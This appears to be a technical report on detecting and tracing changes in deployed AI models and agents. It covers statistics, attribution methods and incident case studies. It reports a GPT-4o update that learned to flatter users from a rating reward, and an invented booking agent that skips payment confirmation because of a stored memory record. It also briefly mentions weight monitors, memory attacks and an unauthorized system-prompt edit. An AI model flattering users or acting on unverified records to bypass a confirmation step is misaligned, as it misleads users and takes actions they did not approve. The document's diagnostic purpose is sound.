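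Guessing can produce both results when nothing has changed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40%. It gets 60% + 10% = 70% right. If someone asks every question again and the new guesses are independent of the old ones, the share of questions that go from right to wrong is

0.40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5%.

Another 7.5% go from wrong to right, so 15% of the questions seem to have changed in a model that is exactly the same.

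The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a model's accuracy is a and each question has k options, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. Each has a chance of (k − 1)/k of being wrong the second time, so the apparent forgetting in an unchanged model is

(1 − a)/k, or 0.30/4 = 7.5% in this example.

Harmon and colleagues subtract a different amount:

expected by chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

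In the example, the formula removes 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, so 4.5% of the questions would still count as forgotten. This correction is too small because it gives lucky guesses the same chance of being wrong later as any other answer, here 30%. But a model that guessed on a question before will probably guess again, and that guess will be wrong 75% of the time.

In practice, the error may be smaller because real models tend to repeat their answers. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, is almost a null test because the researchers believe its training left it largely unchanged. After their correction, 1.3% of the questions still counted as forgotten and 1.4% as gained. Independent guessing on four-option questions would have left about 3% in each direction. An investigator can avoid these assumptions by asking the original model the questions twice and counting how many answers change. Either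 method estimates how many changes are due to chance but can't identify which ones.

### What further training changed in almost 30 models

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 models and the earlier versions they came from, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows six of the results, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing.

| Model after further training | Forgotten | Gained |
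|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to follow instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on computer code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| QwQ 32B, trained to reason | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, trained to reason | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenMath2 8B, trained on mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Averages are not enough to find which facts changed. The Llama model's net gain was only 0.6 points, although more than a fifth of its answers had changed.

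Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. Some models trained on code gave a number instead of the requested option letter, and others put their answers inside Python programs. Code models also seemed to forget much more when questions came in an ordinary chat format than when they followed worked examples. Before concluding that a model has lost a fact, an investigator should therefore read some of the failed answers and ask the question in another form.

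### New facts can displace similar old ones

Knowing what a provider added to the training data can help an investigator decide which facts to test. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) began with facts that a model recalled correctly under several different prompts, which excludes most lucky guesses.

Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other known facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy on those facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they trained the model only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

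The model was most likely to forget old facts that resembled the new ones. After it learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. If the booking agent's provider has trained the model on hundreds of new hotels, an investigator should start by testing what it knows about the hotels it learned about earlier.

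The measured loss also depends on the baseline. In a test with general instruction data, Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run but only 2.6 points below the original model's. The peak was higher than the original level because early training had made the model better at giving answers in the expected form.

### Facts that leave a trace after the answer is gone

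Asking for a single answer can miss knowledge that a model holds weakly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested a Llama model on 800 medical terms and their official codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms. The researchers then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one was right.

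During fine-tuning, the model learned the codes it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. This suggests that one right answer in 50 was usually more than luck. The threshold works because a model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit code. It would not work for four-option questions, where 50 random guesses would almost always include the right answer.

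Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested the model after every pass and recorded when it gained or lost each fact. A provider could test saved checkpoints in the same way to narrow down when a fact disappeared.

With grey-box access, an investigator can look for a trace in the token probabilities. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each round of training, they measured the log probability of a sentence stating each earlier fact and calculated

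remaining trace = (log p now − log p originally) / (log p just after learning − log p originally).

For example, if the log probability rose from −40 to −10 when the model learned the fact and later fell to −19, the remaining trace is 21/30, or 70%.

When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. In 54 cases across three training runs, the model failed every question about a fact, but the median remaining trace was 69%. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so newer facts seem to have displaced older ones without completely erasing them.

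O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could recover the forgotten facts. A sentence can also become more probable because the model has learned its style. To rule this out, an investigator should measure the change in probability for similar sentences the model has never seen.

### Testing ten thousand facts at once

Even a good test produces many false alarms when an investigator applies it to thousands of facts. Suppose the travel company tests 10,000 facts, of which 100 have really changed. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. On average, the company will get

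100 × 0.80 = 80 true flags

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false flags.

Only 14% of the 575 flags are correct, so anyone who tries to explain a flagged fact will usually be explaining noise.

The Bonferroni correction, one of three common remedies, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the company flags a fact only if its p-value is below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%, but it misses most real changes.

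The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of flags that are false. To keep that share to 10% on average, the company would do the following:

1. Sort the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position i with i × 0.10 / 10,000. The twentieth p-value, for example, has to be no larger than 0.0002.
3. Find the last position that meets this condition, and flag every fact up to and including it.

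A third approach is to retest the flagged facts with fresh runs of both versions. Only 575 facts are left to test, so the company can use more runs per fact. With four times as many runs per fact, retesting adds 23% to the original number of runs.

The table shows the average result of each approach, assuming every real change is just large enough for the original test to find it 80% of the time.

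| Approach | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for each fact | 80 | 495 |
| Bonferroni correction | 4 | almost none |
| Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% | 18 | 2 |
| Retest of the 575 flagged facts, with a Bonferroni correction | 76 | almost none |

Retesting works best here because it concentrates the extra runs on the facts most likely to have changed. But it requires access to the March model, or a large enough store of its answers. The retest must also exclude the runs that produced the flags, since the chance results that led the company to flag some facts would otherwise be counted again.

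Estimating how many facts have changed is easier than identifying them. The company would expect 500 flags if nothing had changed, but it got 575. Each real change adds 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 flags on average, so the estimated number of changed facts is 75/0.75 = 100. If the tests are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 160. The company can therefore be confident that the model has lost or gained some facts, even before it can identify any of them.

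### Finding the document that taught a fact

Once an investigator has identified a fact, they may need to find where the model learned it. The training passages that most affect the model's answer may not be the ones that state the fact, so searching the data for statements of the fact can miss them.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues made this difference clear in 2024 with TrackStar, a method that compares gradients, much as influence functions do. They used it on a model with 8 billion parameters, searching its training set of more than 160 billion tokens. To check whether a passage influenced an answer, they trained the model on the passage for one more step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

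TrackStar was better at finding influential passages than BM25, which only matches words, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages supported an answer indirectly, by making a certain kind of answer or a common name more likely. For the booking agent, a hundred pages saying that other cheap fares are non-refundable might have more influence than the one page that mentions the fare in question. The influential passages and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models trained on more text.

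Using their 2026 benchmark, described earlier, Yu and colleagues showed that changing the loss and scoring only the most relevant tokens greatly improves gradient methods at this task. The benchmark tests tracing of facts that a model has learned, but someone investigating drift may need to know why a model has lost a fact.

When a model loses a fact, the cause may lie outside the document that taught it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. For each part, they either repeated a single statement or used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and questions with answers. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about the original fact at the end.

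| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the model learned the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the way it learned the original fact hardly mattered. An investigator should therefore search the later training data for examples that make the correct answer less likely. The 38-point difference may come from the size of the updates rather than the variety of the examples, because repeating one statement also changed the weights more.

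### Records with two dates

Facts in an agent's memory are easier to inspect than facts in its weights, but a stored statement can be true at one time and false at another. Interpreting it requires knowing both when the fact held and when the agent stored it. For example, an airline might stop refunding its Basic fare on 1 May, and the booking agent might learn this on 20 May.

| Stored statement | True from | True until | Stored on |
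|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fares are refundable | 1 January | 30 April | 3 January |
| Basic fares are non-refundable | 1 May | no end date | 20 May |

If the agent treated a Basic fare as refundable on 10 May, its memory was out of date and it could not have known better. By 25 May the store held the correct statement, so if the agent made the same mistake then, it either failed to retrieve that statement or read it and still acted on the old one. With only one date per record, the investigator might blame the agent for the first mistake or attribute the second to outdated memory.

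Some memory systems already keep part of this information. Zep gives each fact a period of validity and ends that period when it detects a contradiction. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps old values and ranks their sources. In its example, a user says on day 1 that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14. On day 3 a document lists version 12, but the system keeps version 14 because it ranks users above documents. On day 9 a migration log records version 16, and the system updates the value. Someone who asks on day 10 what was true on day 6 still gets version 14.

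LEDGER defines both dates but in practice treats them as the same. If a user says on Friday that the company migrated last Tuesday, the system dates the change to Friday. It would therefore record 20 May as the start of the new fare rule, and the investigator could not tell that the agent's information had been wrong since 1 May.

When a user asks LEDGER to forget a fact, LEDGER erases every value of that fact and keeps only a note that it deleted something. This protects the user's privacy, but an investigator can no longer see what the agent believed before the deletion.

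Islam and colleagues tested LEDGER on a coding workload they built themselves. The version that also searches past conversations answered 91% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 83% when the model was given the full history. On a public benchmark, both approaches scored 74.8%, but LEDGER used 1% as much text.

### Acting on an old fact when the new one is in view

Even with good records, an agent can read the current fact and still use the old one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this failure "state drift" in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*. They use "drift" in a different sense from this report, since an agent can make this mistake from its first day without changing.

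The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions with all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so retrieval could not be at fault. It answered 36 incorrectly. LLM judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those failures (44%) came from using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human labellers assigned fewer failures to this category, so the researchers treat the judges' figures as upper bounds. Such failures therefore occurred on at most about 5% of all the questions.

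The judges blamed outdated facts for 10 of 14 failures on questions whose answers depended on several conversations, but for only 2 of 8 on questions about a single updated fact. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent may notice an update without working out its consequences. For example, the booking agent might learn that two of four travellers have dropped out and still book two rooms.

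It is difficult to judge the cause of each failure afterwards, so Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 invented scenarios in which the current and outdated answers are both known in advance. For example, if a booking has changed from two rooms to one, an agent that books two has used the old state, while booking five indicates a different error. In some scenarios a new message should not change the answer, which exposes systems that simply use the latest value. AgingBench's revision score also counts outdated answers, but it does not distinguish between failing to retrieve a fact and failing to use it once retrieved.

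When given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the current answer only 14.9% of the time. It scored 20.5% with the best existing alternative and 36.3% with StateMem, the researchers' system. StateMem stores the current facts with links between them, and when one changes, it flags the dependent facts for rechecking. For example, it would link the room booking to the number of travellers. Each figure comes from a single run, and the same team built both the benchmark and StateMem.

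For the booking agent, the investigator can check the log to see whether the current fact was in context when the agent acted. If it was, the investigator can run a counterfactual replay with the old record neutralised and the current one left in place. If the agent then acts correctly, the old record was interfering. If it still makes the mistake, it may not be using either record, and the mistake may come from the model's weights.

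### When conduct changes but knowledge does not

All these methods look for a fact that changed. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model's conduct can also change while its factual knowledge stays almost the same.

They started from a theory in cognitive therapy that a person's reactions to events come from core beliefs, such as "I am incapable" or "I am unlovable". They wrote 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who believes they are incapable would. They did the same for five other beliefs, including the opposite belief, "I am capable". They then used LoRA to fine-tune ten open models on one set at a time.

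They measured the effect with a questionnaire of 96 everyday situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The training data contained only immediate reactions, but much of the questionnaire asked about other things, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain an event. On those parts, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average before training, and chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

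The training also affected unrelated tasks. The researchers compared the "incapable" and "capable" versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on factual questions, using three training runs for Llama and one for each of the others.

When the models had to give an answer, the accuracy of the "incapable" and "capable" versions differed by about 2 points at most. When they could also answer "I don't know", the "incapable" versions did so 7 to 16 percentage points more often. Wu and colleagues found that, even on questions both versions got right when they had to answer, the "incapable" version declined to answer 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one.

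When a model starts answering "I don't know" more often, an investigator comparing answers question by question could easily mistake the change for forgetting. If the investigator scores those replies as wrong, hundreds of facts may seem to have disappeared even though the model can still state them. The investigator should therefore count those replies separately and repeat the questions without offering "I don't know" as an option.

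The researchers measured 17 behaviours, and two of their predictions held in all five sets: the effect on "I don't know", and that models trained on reactions from someone who feels worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. Training on the belief of being unlovable had no clear effect of its own. The shift on the questionnaire fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt.

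### Dispositions that correspond to no single fact

These experiments support the view that some dispositions do not come from any one fact. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the training replies, so an investigator would seldom find a sentence such as "I am incapable". When Wu and colleagues trained a model on only the replies from which the belief was hardest to infer, the effect was smaller overall but spread to the untrained parts of the questionnaire in about the same proportion.

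One could object that the model did learn a single fact, that it is incapable, and that the investigator only has to find the sentence that states it. After training, the models were more likely to choose direct statements of this belief, and describing the belief in a prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

But a sentence that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily what caused it. If the model's view of itself caused the other changes, one might expect the effects of training to spread from that view to other responses. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied which kind of response the training data contained and did not detect the effects spreading in that direction. The self-description may therefore be another symptom of the change. The researchers use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses and do not claim that the model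 stores a proposition.

The two explanations imply different behaviour in the booking agent. If the model has forgotten that Basic fares are non-refundable, it should skip confirmation mainly on Basic fares, and adding the correct rule to the prompt should make it ask for confirmation again. If it has become hastier in general, it should skip confirmation on many kinds of payment, including those whose rules it can state correctly. The company should also try adding an equally long but irrelevant fare rule instead, since any reminder about fares might make the agent more careful.

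## Investigating a suspected change in order

A company that suspects its agent has changed could begin with almost any of the methods described so far. Starting with the cheap ones saves money and makes the company less likely to find a convincing cause for a change that never happened. The table compares the main families of methods. "Partly" means a method narrows a question down without settling it.

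| Methods | Questions answered | Access needed | Main cost | Strongest evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for any change in a model's output | Detection | Text, or token probabilities for the cheapest version | $0.14 to $146 a year for hourly checks | AUC of about 0.9 on small known changes | Alarms over harmless changes, such as new hardware |
| Scored test questions | Detection; explanation partly | Text | Hundreds of runs per version | Kaplan measured a 30-point fall after training on 75% harmful data | Misses behaviours and settings nobody tested |
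| Movement along trait directions | Detection partly | Weights | Fine-tuned models to calibrate the monitor | Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous versions | Breaks down on unfamiliar models |
| Questions at several points in a long run | Detection | Text and saved sessions | Long inputs, each with a control | *ContextEcho* found a changed manner in 17 of 23 models | Judges disagree about the size of the change |
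| Listing differences between answers | Explanation | Text from both versions | About 1,500 paired prompts and a judge | Kempf and colleagues found an undocumented rise in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers | Misses behaviour the prompts don't bring out |
| Comparing two versions' activations | Explanation partly | Both sets of weights | Running both models, and sometimes training a crosscoder | GPT-5 named the purpose of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models | Weak signal after broad training |
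| Editing prompts | Explanation; source tracing partly | Text | About $2 per investigation, plus running the model | Karvonen and colleagues cut an error from 26 to 1 of 30 answers by renaming two parameters | One edit changes several things |
| Training-data attribution | Source tracing partly | Training data, usually weights | Retraining to check the ranking | Xiao and Aranguri cut harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9% | Many examples teach the same thing |
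| Swapping components | Source tracing partly | Old prompts, tools and memory | About 200 runs per swap | After a silent tool change, Xu and colleagues' agents succeeded 23% of the time with old experience and 63% without it | Parts that matter only together |
| Counterfactual replay | Source tracing and fact-level, for memory records | Saved states and logs | Ten or more runs per record | *DriftGuard*, trained on replays, cut successful attacks from 20–77% to 3–6% | Two records that are each enough |
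| Comparing answers question by question | Fact-level partly | Text from both versions | Thousands of questions, plus retests | Harmon and colleagues found that over a fifth of a model's answers had changed behind a net gain of 0.6 points | Counts guesses and format errors as lost facts |

Most of this evidence comes from changes researchers made deliberately, so it shows what a method can do when there is a change to find. The costs also leave out some preparation, such as finding prompts with tied answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that this takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints.

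### Six steps, each with a stopping rule

1. Check the logs and the judge. List everything that changed between the two dates, read some of the transcripts behind the complaint, and have today's judge rescore the old transcripts. Stop if a different mix of requests or a changed judge accounts for the difference.
2. Measure the noise. Run a null test and calculate the minimum detectable drift. If smaller changes would matter, add runs before going on.
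3. Confirm the change on new runs, leaving out the runs that raised the suspicion. Stop if the whole interval lies within equivalence bounds set beforehand. If the interval is too wide to tell, the result is undecided and it is too early to look for a cause.
4. Describe the change in a sentence that predicts what the agent will do on new requests, and test the prediction. Stop if the new behaviour is harmless or intended.
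5. Swap components. Begin by running the old prompt, tools and memory together on the current model. If the old behaviour doesn't return, the cause is probably in the model or the software that serves it, and a customer without the weights can only report the problem or switch models. If it does return, swap the parts one at a time. Stop when restoring one part brings the old behaviour back and the company can manage without the new version of that part.
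6. Trace the cause within that part. For memory, replay runs with single records neutralised. For a prompt, remove one line at a time. For weights, the provider can rank the training data and retrain. Stop when removing the suspect restores the old behaviour on new runs. If that works only for a whole group of records or examples, report the group.

This order applies when nobody has a strong suspect yet. If the change log shows a single recent change that the company can safely undo, the company should undo it first and measure afterwards. It should do the same when the new behaviour is harming customers. Before undoing anything, it should save a copy of the faulty configuration, because nobody can trace the cause later without it.

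Some faults are obvious without statistics. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer shows that something is wrong, though not how often it happens. Skipping the new runs is riskier than skipping the statistics, because the figures that prompt an investigation are often unusually bad by chance.

### The booking agent, from alarm to record

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a weekly check of 50 requests in June, the booking agent asked for confirmation 37 times (74%), compared with 90% in March. The company takes these figures from the payment log, so it doesn't need a judge. Its change log lists three changes since March, and it isn't obvious which one to revert: a shorter system prompt, a new payment tool or the customer memory.

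For the null test, the company compares two batches of 100 March runs, in which the agent asked 91 and 89 times. With 200 runs per version, the company can expect to detect a fall of about 10 points. It then gives the June agent the same 200 requests it used in March, none of which were in the weekly check.

| Configuration (200 runs each, invented figures) | Asked for confirmation |
|---|---|
| March agent, recorded in March | 90% |
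| June agent | 78% |
| March prompt, tools and memory on the current model | 91% |
| June agent with the March prompt | 79% |
| June agent with the March payment tool | 77% |
| June agent with the March memory | 89% |
| March prompt and tools with the June memory, on the current model | 80% |

The fall is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19, so the change is real but probably smaller than it appeared in the weekly check. Half the requests came from returning customers. The agent asked new customers 90 times out of 100 in both months, but for returning customers this fell from 90 times out of 100 to 66 in June. The pattern was similar in 100 further requests, where the agent asked 46 of 50 new customers and 33 of 50 returning ones.

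The swaps in both directions suggest that the memory caused the change. Restoring the old memory raises the rate by 11 points (interval 4 to 18), and adding the new memory to the March set-up lowers it by a similar amount.

The company then restores one June run to the point just before the agent paid without asking. By then the agent had read five records. The agent pays without asking in 18 of 20 unaltered continuations. When neutral text replaces the record "Payments are pre-approved", the count falls to 3. Replacing any one of the other four records instead, including "Customer dislikes being asked twice", leaves the count between 16 and 19.

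After about 1,400 runs, the company can say that this record caused the agent to skip the question in that run, but it has not shown that the record explains the whole fall. To test that, it would have to remove only that record and repeat the 200 requests. The rate with the old memory is also compatible with a remaining fall of up to 7 points, so there may be a second cause. In March, before the customer memory existed, the agent already skipped the question 10% of the time.

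Replay also cannot show whether the record is true. Perhaps one customer did approve every payment for a trip in advance, and the software stored that approval without the customer's name. The agent would then have been right to skip the confirmation question only for that customer. The company needs the log of what entered memory to settle this. The company has also tested only confirmations, so the agent may have changed in other ways.

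### GPT-4o in April 2025

Companies' own accounts of incidents show how this order might have worked in practice, although each company chose what to disclose. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that many users complained before OpenAI withdrew the update.

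The update had passed OpenAI's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

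The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had also trained the model on it. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial's measures included such ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. Fixed questions scored for sycophancy would have been a more independent check. Listing differences between the old and new models' answers might have revealed the flattery even if nobody had thought to test for it, because it appeared in ordinary conversation.

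OpenAI reverted first and looked for the cause afterwards. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was the right order because the likely cause was obvious and people were using the model for personal advice.

The rollback could not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, changes to memory and fresher data each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, but it reported no training runs with different combinations of the three, so its explanation remains a hypothesis.

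### Faults that reached only some requests

Users were also ahead of the tests when Claude's answers deteriorated in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and that the company opened an investigation only in late August. It found three overlapping faults:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers.
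- A configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

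Averaging over all requests makes such faults very hard to detect. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time and fails on every misrouted request. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its success rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points, and by the earlier formula a test would need about 28,000 runs per version to detect the change. If 16% are misrouted, about 104 runs per version would be enough. Testing each type of server separately avoids this problem, because results from working servers no longer mask failures on the broken ones. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

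The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the deeper bug. It appeared only for certain batch sizes and could vanish when someone switched on debugging tools. Cheap one-token checks suit a fault that drops the most probable token, but a handful of requests could easily have missed this one. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It reverted the code on Sonnet 4 too but never reproduced the bug there, so the bug is only a possible cause for that model.

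### An investigation without a single cause

When users complained in autumn 2025, OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, tested each type of hardware. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed them. The team also required all OpenAI staff to use the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), which left fewer possible causes to examine.

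The team then tested one hypothesis after another and found several small problems but no large one. A bug made the agent switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were using compaction, and performance fell as compactions accumulated. Customers were also connecting more tools, which may account for some of the complaints. Evaluations of two months of prompt changes showed no regression.

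Stopping there was reasonable, but such a result covers only the hypotheses and tasks tested. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, traces a separate regression to a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. johnzfitch reported it in January 2026 with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it. The team had compared versions from before and after that release, so its evaluations probably didn't use the affected part of the software.

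### Grok's instructions in 2025

In May 2025, the Grok bot that replies to posts on X began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. Neowin (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorized change made to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change had bypassed the company's review process. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

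A change log would have been enough here, because xAI could have found the edit within minutes by automatically comparing the live prompt with the last approved version, and skipped every later step. The company began publishing its prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

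Two months later, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reported an early explanation from Lucas Hansen, a programmer who cofounded the nonprofit CivAI. xAI had changed Grok's instructions the day before, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The change was an obvious suspect because the timing fitted and the content seemed relevant.

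xAI later named a different cause. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, attributes the behaviour to a code update late on 7 July that brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions and ran other experiments, then singled out three lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

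Investigators should log the full text the model receives, because software can add lines that are missing from the published prompt file. Comparing that text from before and after the update would have revealed the old instructions. But xAI published no rates from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether each line was enough on its own, the lines acted together, or the instructions Hansen noticed contributed.

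The incident still had effects after the lines were removed. Willison (2025) quotes a later explanation from xAI that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" episode. The bot's earlier output had become an input, and xAI had to change the prompt again.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026, but at first Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The company quickly established that its API was unaffected, which narrowed the search to the harness. Tests that query the API directly would therefore have missed the problems.

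The lower reasoning effort was the easiest of the three causes to identify, because Anthropic had made the change deliberately and knew from its tests to expect slightly worse results. Anthropic restored the old default after users objected.

The bug that discarded earlier reasoning took more than a week to confirm. It began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test in a fresh session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. Asking the same questions in copies of a session, with and without a break of over an hour, would have exposed it. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code change to two of its models for review, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This does not show how well the method would work in a real search, where the faulty change has not yet been identified.

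The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small can take thousands of runs to detect reliably.

Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran, so the drop could be due to chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models. Reverting the line had little downside, so stronger proof wasn't necessary.

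### From a favourite word to a training reward

The same month, OpenAI published a more complete trace in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to count the two words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch. OpenAI did not find this alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger rise.

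OpenAI next checked where the word appeared. Responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with that setting as without it. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

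This explains the habit when the Nerdy prompt is present, but the word was also spreading without that prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it, possibly because later training reused answers that contained the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data did find many examples with the words.

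The inference is plausible, but a third factor could have raised both rates. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and keep everything else the same, but OpenAI reports no such run. It has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. If the goblins disappear from a later model, we will know that the repair worked, but not which change was needed.
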